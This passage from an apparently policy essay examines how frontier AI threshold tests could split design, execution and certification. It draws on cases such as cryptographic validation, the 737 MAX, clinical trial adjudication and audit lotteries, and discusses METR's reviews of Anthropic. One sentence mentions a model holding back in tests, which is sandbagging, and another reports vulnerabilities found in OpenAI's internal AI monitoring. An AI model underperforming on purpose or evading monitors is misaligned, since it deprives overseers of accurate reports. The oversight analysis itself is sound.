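Suppose there is a 5% chance that the funder successfully pressures all three bodies. Each body also has about a 5.3% chance of capture by some other route, so its total chance of capture is still 10%. The probability that all three are captured rises from 0.1% to about 5%, a fiftyfold increase. With checks that catch 70% of tilts, the chance of a blocked halt rises from 2.5% to about 6.3%. Examining the bodies one at a time would not reveal any difference.

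Regulators can reduce this risk by charging every developer a levy and fixing each body's budget several years ahead. Public money is not necessarily safer, because a finance ministry that funds the designer, the executor and the certifier may badly want a national company to win. In *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions*, Estache and Martimort argue for treating a government as many bodies, each with its own constituency. By that test, three agencies that answer to the same minister are not separate, because they share a constituency.

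A body also depends on whoever chooses it. An executor that hopes the developer will hire it again has a reason to please the developer, even if its fee for the current contract is fixed.

### Paid laboratories, government certificates

US federal agencies buy encryption products that one organisation has tested and another has certified. The government publishes the standard, and the vendor pays an accredited private laboratory to test its product. A programme run by NIST, the US standards institute, and Canada's government then reviews the laboratory's report and issues the validation. The programme has validated more than 5,000 cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that do the encryption, and more than 1,000 of those validations are active.

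NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) states that the laboratories and NIST each charge for their part, so the vendor pays at both stages. Even so, the laboratories do find faults. In figures NIST released in the programme's early years, testing had uncovered security flaws in 80 of 164 modules and documentation errors in 158.

Those findings are encouraging, but a halt trigger creates different incentives. A vendor can usually repair a flaw and still get its certificate, so a laboratory helps its client by reporting one. Under a halt trigger, a laboratory's report of a dangerous capability could force its client to halt a training run.

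The scheme's worst known failure came from the design stage. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, that the US National Security Agency had promoted. Cryptographers soon warned that whoever chose its constants could hold a secret key for predicting its output. Documents leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the agency held such a key, and NIST withdrew the generator the next year. Laboratories and reviewers had meanwhile validated products containing it because it met the standard, and nobody at those later stages had the job of questioning the standard itself.

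The programme's other weakness is delay. A laboratory must pay NIST's fee before a review begins, and NIST's *Modules In Process List* shows that the programme, the laboratory or the vendor may then have to act next. *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, by the consultancy Corsec, records waits for products under the newer standard rising from 647 days in October to 728 the following May. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* reports that the whole process takes 18 to 30 months and can easily cost more than $200,000. NIST has responded with interim validations for part of the queue, and atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* describes a joint project with laboratories and vendors to automate the work.

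### Many judges for one signal

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 separates measurement from judgement more sharply. Its monitoring network, designed to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, detects signals that explosions send through the ground, sea and air, and samples the air for radioactive particles. An international data centre in Vienna collects the signals, works out where and when each event happened, and can screen out events that look natural. Under the treaty, member states make the final judgement about what an event was.

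The states also get the raw data, so a biased analyst in Vienna couldn't hide an explosion for long. Funding is also spread out, with the largest contributor paying roughly a fifth of the budget. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, including a very small one in 2006, when the network was far from complete.

Shared data can also help correct a powerful member's mistake. In August 1997 US officials suspected that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists used records from several countries to place the seismic event under the Kara Sea, well away from the test site. In November the CIA accepted an outside expert panel's conclusion that the event had not been a nuclear explosion.

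This is the duplicated arrangement from the calculation, in which blocking a finding requires capturing many judges, but it doesn't produce a single verdict. If the treaty were in force, an on-site inspection would need at least 30 votes from its 51-member executive council. The treaty still lacks the ratifications it needs, so nobody has tried this. A halt trigger has to produce an answer within weeks. It could use the same duplication by sending the same coded answers to three certifiers and accepting the verdict of any two. Sending the logs to everyone, as the data centre does with its seismic records, would be reckless when they describe how to build a weapon.

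### The 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees paid by the company could approve designs and tests for the agency. An FAA office of a few dozen people supervised them. Boeing planned and ran many of the tests meant to show that its 737 MAX was safe, and it employed many of the people who accepted the results.

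Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty reading from one sensor activated MCAS, new software that pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The US House transportation committee concluded in September 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and supervised too little. The committee found that Boeing had known since 2012 that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator. The pilot judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not give the FAA this result, although safety assessments assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees doing the FAA's work, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

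Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the company did not submit certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they had not known. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete system, and that the FAA knew too little about it to judge Boeing's plans independently.

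It is mostly fair to describe the Boeing case as a company certifying itself, but the House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour on other safety questions. Moving every delegated task back to the FAA would have stopped Boeing employees from certifying Boeing's work, but FAA managers could still have overruled their experts. For a halt trigger, the certifier would need its own experts, direct access to the executor's records, and a rule that managers must publish their reasons when they overrule a technical finding.

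### Site doctors and independent committees

Clinical trials, unlike the aircraft case, can provide two rulings on the same events. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* describes the usual arrangement. Doctors at each hospital first decide whether a patient has had an event such as a stroke. They then send scans and records to a central committee, and the analysis usually uses the committee's ruling instead of theirs.

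Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* combined 47 trials with 275,078 patients. It divided the treatment effect based on the hospital doctors' assessments by the effect based on the central committees' assessments, so a ratio below 1 means the doctors' assessments made the new treatment look better. The ratio was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04), so on average the two sets of assessments gave the same treatment effect.

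In most of those trials, the hospital doctors didn't know which treatment each patient was getting, which removed the main source of bias. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* examined trials where the doctors did know, and found that they slightly overstated how well the drugs delayed the disease (ratio 0.95, interval 0.91 to 0.98). If a trial can blind its doctors, it may hardly need the committee.

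Who picks the cases also matters. In ten of Cochrane's trials, doctors who knew the treatment chose which events the committee saw, and the ratio was 1.11. In two trials where such doctors did not control the selection, it was 0.76. Each interval includes 1, and two trials are weak evidence, though the differences between the groups were statistically significant. A certifier who reads only the runs the executor has flagged would, like those ten committees, be relying on someone else's selection.

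Agreement between hospital doctors and independent reviewers in clinical trials is weak evidence against paying for a separate certifier of threshold tests. A trial compares two groups of patients, so an error that affects both largely cancels out, whereas a threshold test compares one score with a fixed line. Tang, Dang and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for Pfizer, pooled 70 studies of blood cancer in *Concordance in assessments between investigators and blinded independent central review*. Hospital doctors and independent reviewers agreed on whether the result was statistically significant in all 33 comparisons where the study had tested this for its main outcome. Yet across 23 comparisons of how many patients responded to treatment, the hospital doctors counted more responses in both groups. The odds of a response were 1.23 times as high by their count as by the reviewers' in the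 treated group, and 1.30 times as high in the control group.

In a threshold test, a 1.23-fold difference in the odds is enough to lower a 55% success rate to about 50%. The chance of missing the threshold would then rise from 7% to nearly half, solely because of who did the marking. However, Tang and colleagues found almost no average difference in 29 trials without a control group, which are the trials most like a threshold test.

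The gap was larger for heart failure. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) covers seven trials with 46,691 patients, all sponsored by Novartis, which also employs several of the researchers. Committees confirmed between 61.6% and 88.0% of the hospital admissions that local doctors had attributed to heart failure. The estimated treatment effects were nearly the same with either count. But in one trial the doctors reported about 1,810 such admissions and the committee confirmed 1,128, so a rule with a threshold of 1,500 admissions would have given opposite results depending on which count was used.

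The committees weren't clearly right, either. In the largest of the heart failure trials, 36.7% of patients whose admission the committee confirmed later died, compared with 36.4% of those whose admission it rejected and 14.2% of those with no reported admission. Wandel and colleagues note that a committee may reject an event just because the paperwork is incomplete.

A committee can also shift a result. Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*, used a lawsuit to obtain the committee's rulings from a large trial of the heart drug ticagrelor. The committee differed from the hospitals on 211 of the 1,878 events that decided the main result. Of these differences, 139 favoured ticagrelor and 72 favoured the older drug. Serebruany and colleagues say that ticagrelor's benefit was not significant when calculated from the hospitals'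 own reports, and that the sponsor's representatives helped choose the committee.

They have long criticised the trial, and they overstate their case by putting the odds of such an imbalance at one in 485 trillion. If each of the 211 differences were a coin toss, a split at least that lopsided in ticagrelor's favour would occur about three times in a million. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, but the imbalance doesn't show that anyone acted improperly. Across all the trial's events, including minor bleeding, the disagreements were nearly balanced (2,706 to 2,535), so a regulator that audited only the overall balance would have missed the imbalance in the events that mattered.

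### Delay, lost knowledge and blame

Splitting the roles adds at least two handovers, and each can create a queue. In the encryption programme, delay hurts the vendor, because it can't sell an unvalidated product to the government. But if a halt trigger lets training continue until the certifier rules, the developer benefits from delay, and a queue of 728 days would make the rule meaningless. The law should reverse this incentive by requiring training to pause automatically if the certifier hasn't ruled within, say, 14 days of receiving the logs. The developer would then have a strong reason to answer questions quickly. Because the certifier could then halt training by doing nothing, it would need a firm budget and a duty to explain any missed deadline.

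Handovers also lose knowledge. The designer may know that five tasks are ambiguous, and the executor may have seen the model come within one step of solving twenty others, but a certifier looking at coded marks sees only passes and failures. Blinding makes this worse, since a certifier who doesn't know which model it is judging can't consider that model's record of holding back in tests. To address this, the certifier could rule blind, then learn the model's name and read the executor's notes. After that, it could order further testing but not withdraw a halt.

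Splitting the roles can also leave no one accountable for a failure. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. No one else stood trial. After a failed threshold test, the designer could truthfully say that it had designed the tasks for better prompts, the executor that it had met the required minimum, and the certifier that it had applied the rule.

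Assigning each numbered choice to a single body reduces this, but some faults don't come from any single choice, such as a set of tasks that works on the designer's computers but fails on the developer's. The certifier should be responsible for those faults, since it sees the whole record last and can refuse to rule until someone fixes them. Whether a named official should also be personally liable is a separate decision, and it would be unfair to hold a certifier liable without the power to reopen the test.

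## Who designs, runs and certifies frontier AI tests now

As of December 2026, leading AI companies usually set their own thresholds, run the tests and declare the results. Outsiders have gained much closer access over the past year, but they mostly use it to check work the developer has already done. No outsider can yet order a leading AI company to repeat a threshold test, with the possible exception of the European Commission.

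### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

Most capability thresholds come from the developers' own frontier safety frameworks. The idea came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the idea to 2023 and lists twelve developers with such a framework by 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

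Each company wrote its own thresholds and can rewrite them. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a group of employees reviewed the test results and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and another employee, the "responsible scaling officer". In each case, the company's own staff therefore designed, ran and certified the tests.

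SaferAI, a French non-profit that grades these frameworks, has a separate criterion for whether outsiders vet a company's test protocols. Anthropic received the highest overall grade in 2025, at 35%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. These overall grades are only weak evidence about vetting because they cover much else, and they predate most of the access outsiders gained in 2026.

Developers do bring in outside testers. In the summer of 2026, METR assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research (METR, 2026). It relied mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, all supplied by Anthropic. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. It then drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final version. METR discloses all this at the top of the summary, but Anthropic still ran most of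 the tests and had a say in how the conclusion was worded.

### Anthropic's early warning threshold

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every few months, and METR has reviewed several of them. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. A staff survey had too few respondents, and Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, supported it.

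The next report, in August, covered the months to July. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", although its best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This means that models scored so close to the top that their scores no longer distinguished them. Anthropic then had to rely more on estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research.

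*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how the public and private versions of the report described that speed-up differently. The public version described it as "not yet" a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed the public better than "less than two".

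METR's staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Brinsa, METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not offered the chance. In the three-role scheme, METR was closest to a certifier, but its verdict was not binding.

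METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because models should cross an early warning threshold before the risk becomes high.

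In the second document, most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

On Anthropic's capability index, METR's main estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which could have supported either verdict if a halt trigger had been set at a factor of two. Training would continue under a rule that halts it only if the whole interval is above two, but would stop under a rule that lets it continue only if the whole interval is below two. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted about equally well. When other developers' models were included, the estimate fell to 1.4. A registered analysis plan would have had to choose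 among these methods in advance.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not on the team, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had apparently crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and finds the acceleration unsurprising.

On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The declaration appeared in an amended S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. The threshold applies if the company either observes or expects the acceleration. Anthropic said it based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

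Anthropic and METR ended up fairly close together, but Anthropic chose both the basis and the date of its declaration, which came 118 days after 15 July. Under a halt trigger, a developer that had crossed the line by 15 July could have kept training for those 118 days before anyone with authority declared the crossing.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both November documents. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. A table lists which important evidence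 METR could and could not discuss. METR found some of the removed material hard to describe without revealing it.

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and told readers that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

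Anthropic's reason is serious. If a company has found out how to double the pace of AI research, publishing the method would help its competitors do the same, and a rule meant to slow development should not require that. But for this threshold the same argument applies to nearly all the useful evidence, because data on how AI speeds up research will often show how to speed it up. The company whose conduct is in question also decided what to remove.

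Earlier reviews contained far less that companies might want to redact. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a spring 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but the review was light and relied solely on the company's internal report. By November, METR had seen much more information, but the public saw a smaller share of it.

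Writing in a personal capacity in September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish their evidence so that other scientists can assess their work. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't easily tell a competent investigation from a friendly one, so a company can get away with choosing the latter. Cotra accepted that some redaction is unavoidable, and noted that METR's own report on a hacking incident at the AI company Hugging Face left out the prompts METR had used.

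Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let a second reader see the full evidence. A subpoena would be too slow for a halt trigger. The rule could instead entitle the certifier to see everything the evaluator saw, and let the developer redact only the public version. Competitors would learn no more than they do now, and the verdict would no longer depend on one reader's judgement.

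### How independent METR is

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company give embedded evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the comparison fails because METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and unable to make the company do anything.

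METR's closeness to AI companies is partly social. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

METR takes no cash from AI companies for its assessments, but it does accept tokens, which give it free use of their models. METR states on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges estimates that the tokens are worth millions of dollars. The possibility of losing them matters more than their value as a gift, because METR needs the models to do its research.

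Gyges also traces METR's funding. METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and the programme got its money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the foundation, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that the foundation meant the money for METR but admits having no proof. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so a $10 million grant would not dominate its budget. Readers can't tell from that total how many of the other donors have a stake in an AI company.

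According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator needs expertise in testing frontier models, should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR would meet the first two criteria more easily than the third. No evaluator of an unreleased model can fully meet the third while access is voluntary, because it depends on the developer for that access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, a consultancy. Accenture has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since 2025, which makes its independence at least as debatable as METR's.

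In November, after Gyges wrote, METR publicly disputed Anthropic's account of its own threshold. That answers part of the criticism, because an evaluator that mainly wanted to please its friends would hardly have done it. Gyges's accusation that Amodei was lying to sabotage regulation also goes well beyond the evidence. The complaint about size is still fair, since 28 weeks of one person's work is very little for a company with thousands of employees.

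METR's lack of legal power should come first among the objections, though Gyges ranks it last. Anthropic can refuse a request, redact the evidence or end the arrangement, and a developer facing a halt would have good reason to do all three. Anthropic could still do so if METR had weaker social ties to it and funding with fewer conflicts of interest.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A developer also controls the employees an evaluator needs to question. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

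The three researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

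The public accounts do not show who is right. A company that invites an evaluator in can still have legitimate rules about secrets, and an employee can break them with good intentions. But METR relied on about fifteen staff interviews at Anthropic, and people are likely to be more guarded if they think they could be fired for a badly judged answer. OpenAI has not shut METR out. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities.

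California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with the authority to deal with it, but the list does not include private evaluators. A halt trigger could extend this list to the evaluator and the certifier. The protocol could also name in advance which employees will answer questions and on what subjects, so that an employee would know before the interview which answers the company has permitted.

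### Auditors by 31 December

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It includes a promise to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire their auditors or evaluators and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

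The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they know the standards for the controls the auditors may have to examine. The Accord also sets no standard for the auditors' independence. A developer can pick a firm that sells the developer's products, pay it whatever the two agree on, and replace it after an unwelcome report.

A disclosure rule from company accounting could make it more awkward for AI developers to replace their auditors. A company with shares listed in the United States must report a change of auditor within four business days and describe any recent disagreements with the old one. The company can still dismiss its auditor, but investors can see that it has done so and ask why. A similar rule for AI developers would make these changes public without requiring a new regulator.

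### Europe, California and New York

The European Union has gone further in requiring outside tests. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a straightforward way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

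Signatories to the code promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, as well as running their own tests. A developer may skip the outside testing if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The code suggests searching through a public call open for 20 business days. Because the developer runs the search and judges the applicants, one that wants to avoid outside testing has some incentive to reject them all.

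The AI Act itself also lets the European Commission evaluate a model without the developer's consent. The Commission can do this directly or appoint independent experts, if the developer's information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a serious risk. It can fine a company that refuses access, and it can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. These powers let the Commission choose the tester, but they are aimed at models on the market, whereas a halt trigger has to apply to a model still in training.

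The American state laws mainly require disclosure. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that covers its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could probably comply by reporting that they were hardly involved. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to follow SB 53 closely.

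| Arrangement | Who picks the tester | Who pays | Who can dismiss the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, if METR agrees | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | Anthropic, by ending access |
| White House Accord | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| EU code of practice | Developer, among qualified evaluators | Usually the developer | Developer |
| Commission evaluation under the AI Act | European Commission | European Commission | European Commission |
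| California and New York laws | Developer, if it wants a tester | Developer or the tester's donors | Developer |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | US government | US government | US government |

### Three proposals in Congress

The last row of the table comes from one of three major proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

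The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Without them, officials who wanted to block a model would have to argue case by case about how much capability is too much, probably with the developer's lawyers present. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so delay would hurt the developer, as it does in the encryption programme. But approval before release comes too late to stop training, and a company can use a model for its own research without releasing it.

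Under either bill, who chooses the tester would depend on how the regulator gets its evidence. If the regulator's own staff run the tests, the government picks and pays the testers and can dismiss them. If the regulator accepts reports from firms that developers have hired, the developers still pick, pay and can dismiss the testers, and the government gains only the final decision.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers could not dismiss them, so they would be much more like the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison than METR is. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January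 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until mid-2028.

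## Choosing evaluators by lot

A lottery would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. A public body would keep a list of qualified evaluators, exclude those with a conflict of interest and draw one at random for each threshold test. Developers would fund the tests by paying into a common fund instead of paying the evaluator directly. An independent party would then do a back-check, repeating the measurement on a random sample of the evaluator's work. Governments have tried versions of this system to check factories and town halls.

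### How a draw works

Italy has drawn the auditors of most of its municipalities by lot since December 2012. According to Vannutelli's *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (2022), any certified accountant may apply to join the pool, but larger towns require more experience. Two years' certification is enough for a town of under 5,000 people, while a town of 15,000 or more requires ten years and two previous municipal appointments. Accountants can't audit a town where they work as an official or have sat on the council in the past two years, and they can't hold more than eight appointments at once.

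The interior ministry's local office holds the draw in public, as Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020) explain in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*. A computer picks three names. The first gets the job, and the other two are reserves in case the first refuses or is ineligible. The town can't choose among the three. According to Vannutelli, about 20% of the accountants drawn first refuse, most often because they live far away, and fewer than 3% of towns need a second draw.

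In a threshold test, the public body should publish the list of evaluators and decide all exclusions before the draw, because afterwards the developer knows which evaluator it would like to remove. The draw should take place only after the developer has fixed the model, so that the developer has little time to influence the chosen evaluator. The draw could use a public randomness beacon.

The common fund needs to pay evaluators a fee that covers a thorough test. If the fee is flat, an evaluator who uses half the planned computing keeps the money saved. The fund could avoid this by paying for computing separately, at cost. It would still be paying for staff time that nobody has observed, so it also needs back-checks.

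### 473 factories in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. In two industrial regions, it covered all 473 plants that had to hire private audit firms. Most were textile factories.

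Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

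Duflo and colleagues left 240 plants in this system and put 233 into a new one with four parts:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough for the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
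4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

To find out how often auditors lied under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants that still chose their own auditors. Those auditors didn't know they might be back-checked.

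Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, and 73% of their readings fell in a narrow band just below it. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 19% of readings fell in that band and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

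The plants also polluted less, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on honest reporting. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the old one. Water pollution accounted for most of the drop, and the fall in air pollution was not statistically significant. The drop came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also raised the estimate, which shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings.

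The experiment cannot show how much the lottery contributed, because random assignment, central payment and back-checks started together, and the bonuses were added later for the same plants. The sample had too few plants to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the parts depend on one another. If plants can still choose, an auditor known for leniency wins more business, so back-checks do little. Without back-checks, a plant can quietly pay its assigned auditor. An auditor drawn at random but paid less than the cost of the work will still skip measurements.

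When the bonuses began at the start of the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that the first three parts had left some false reporting in place. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers had to assume that nothing else changed at that time.

Around 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit report in a given year, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for not filing. Choosing evaluators by lot doesn't help if a developer can avoid the test, so a halt trigger needs to treat a missing test as a failed one.

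### Italy's lottery without back-checks

Italy's reform comes closer to a test of a lottery alone. It left auditors' duties and pay rules unchanged and added no back-checks. But it also ended reappointment in practice and brought thousands of new accountants into the pool. Each town joined when its current auditor's three-year term ran out, so researchers could compare towns that joined early with towns that joined later.

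The draw reduced the personal ties it was meant to prevent. Vannutelli found that the share of auditors living in the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%. The share serving a second term fell from 57% to 1%, and the share with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to 1%.

It is harder to say whether the audits improved. In Vannutelli's study of 5,603 towns, budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9% after towns got their first auditor drawn by lot. Towns also collected over 20% more property tax, apparently by finding buildings that owners had not declared. Vannutelli concludes that independent auditors made mayors manage money better. Barone and colleagues found that, under the same reform, reported surpluses fell and more towns showed signs of financial distress. They conclude that independent auditors made towns report their finances more honestly.

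The two studies differ in how they define a surplus and which towns they use for comparison. Barone and colleagues include regions that the reform did not cover. Vannutelli leaves those regions out because they set their own budget rules, and Vannutelli's comparison is cleaner. But if both better and worse accounts count as a success for the lottery, the accounts alone can't show that it failed. Barone and colleagues also looked for faked numbers using Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit comes first in genuine figures. They found less sign of manipulation after the reform in central and southern Italy, but no effect in the country as a whole.

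An AI regulator that chose evaluators by lot without back-checks would face the same problem as Italy. If scores fell after the first draws, it couldn't tell whether the models had become safer or the evaluators weaker. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges' measurements settled this kind of question.

### When random inspection did worse

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on the regulator's own inspections, which the same researchers ran alongside the Gujarat audit study. They doubled the rate of inspection at some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

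*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a policy report on both experiments, gives early figures. Plants in the programme received 3.14 inspections a year, and the others received 1.39. The regulator sent plants in the programme over twice as many notices of violation as the others, but it did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties, such as cutting off their electricity.

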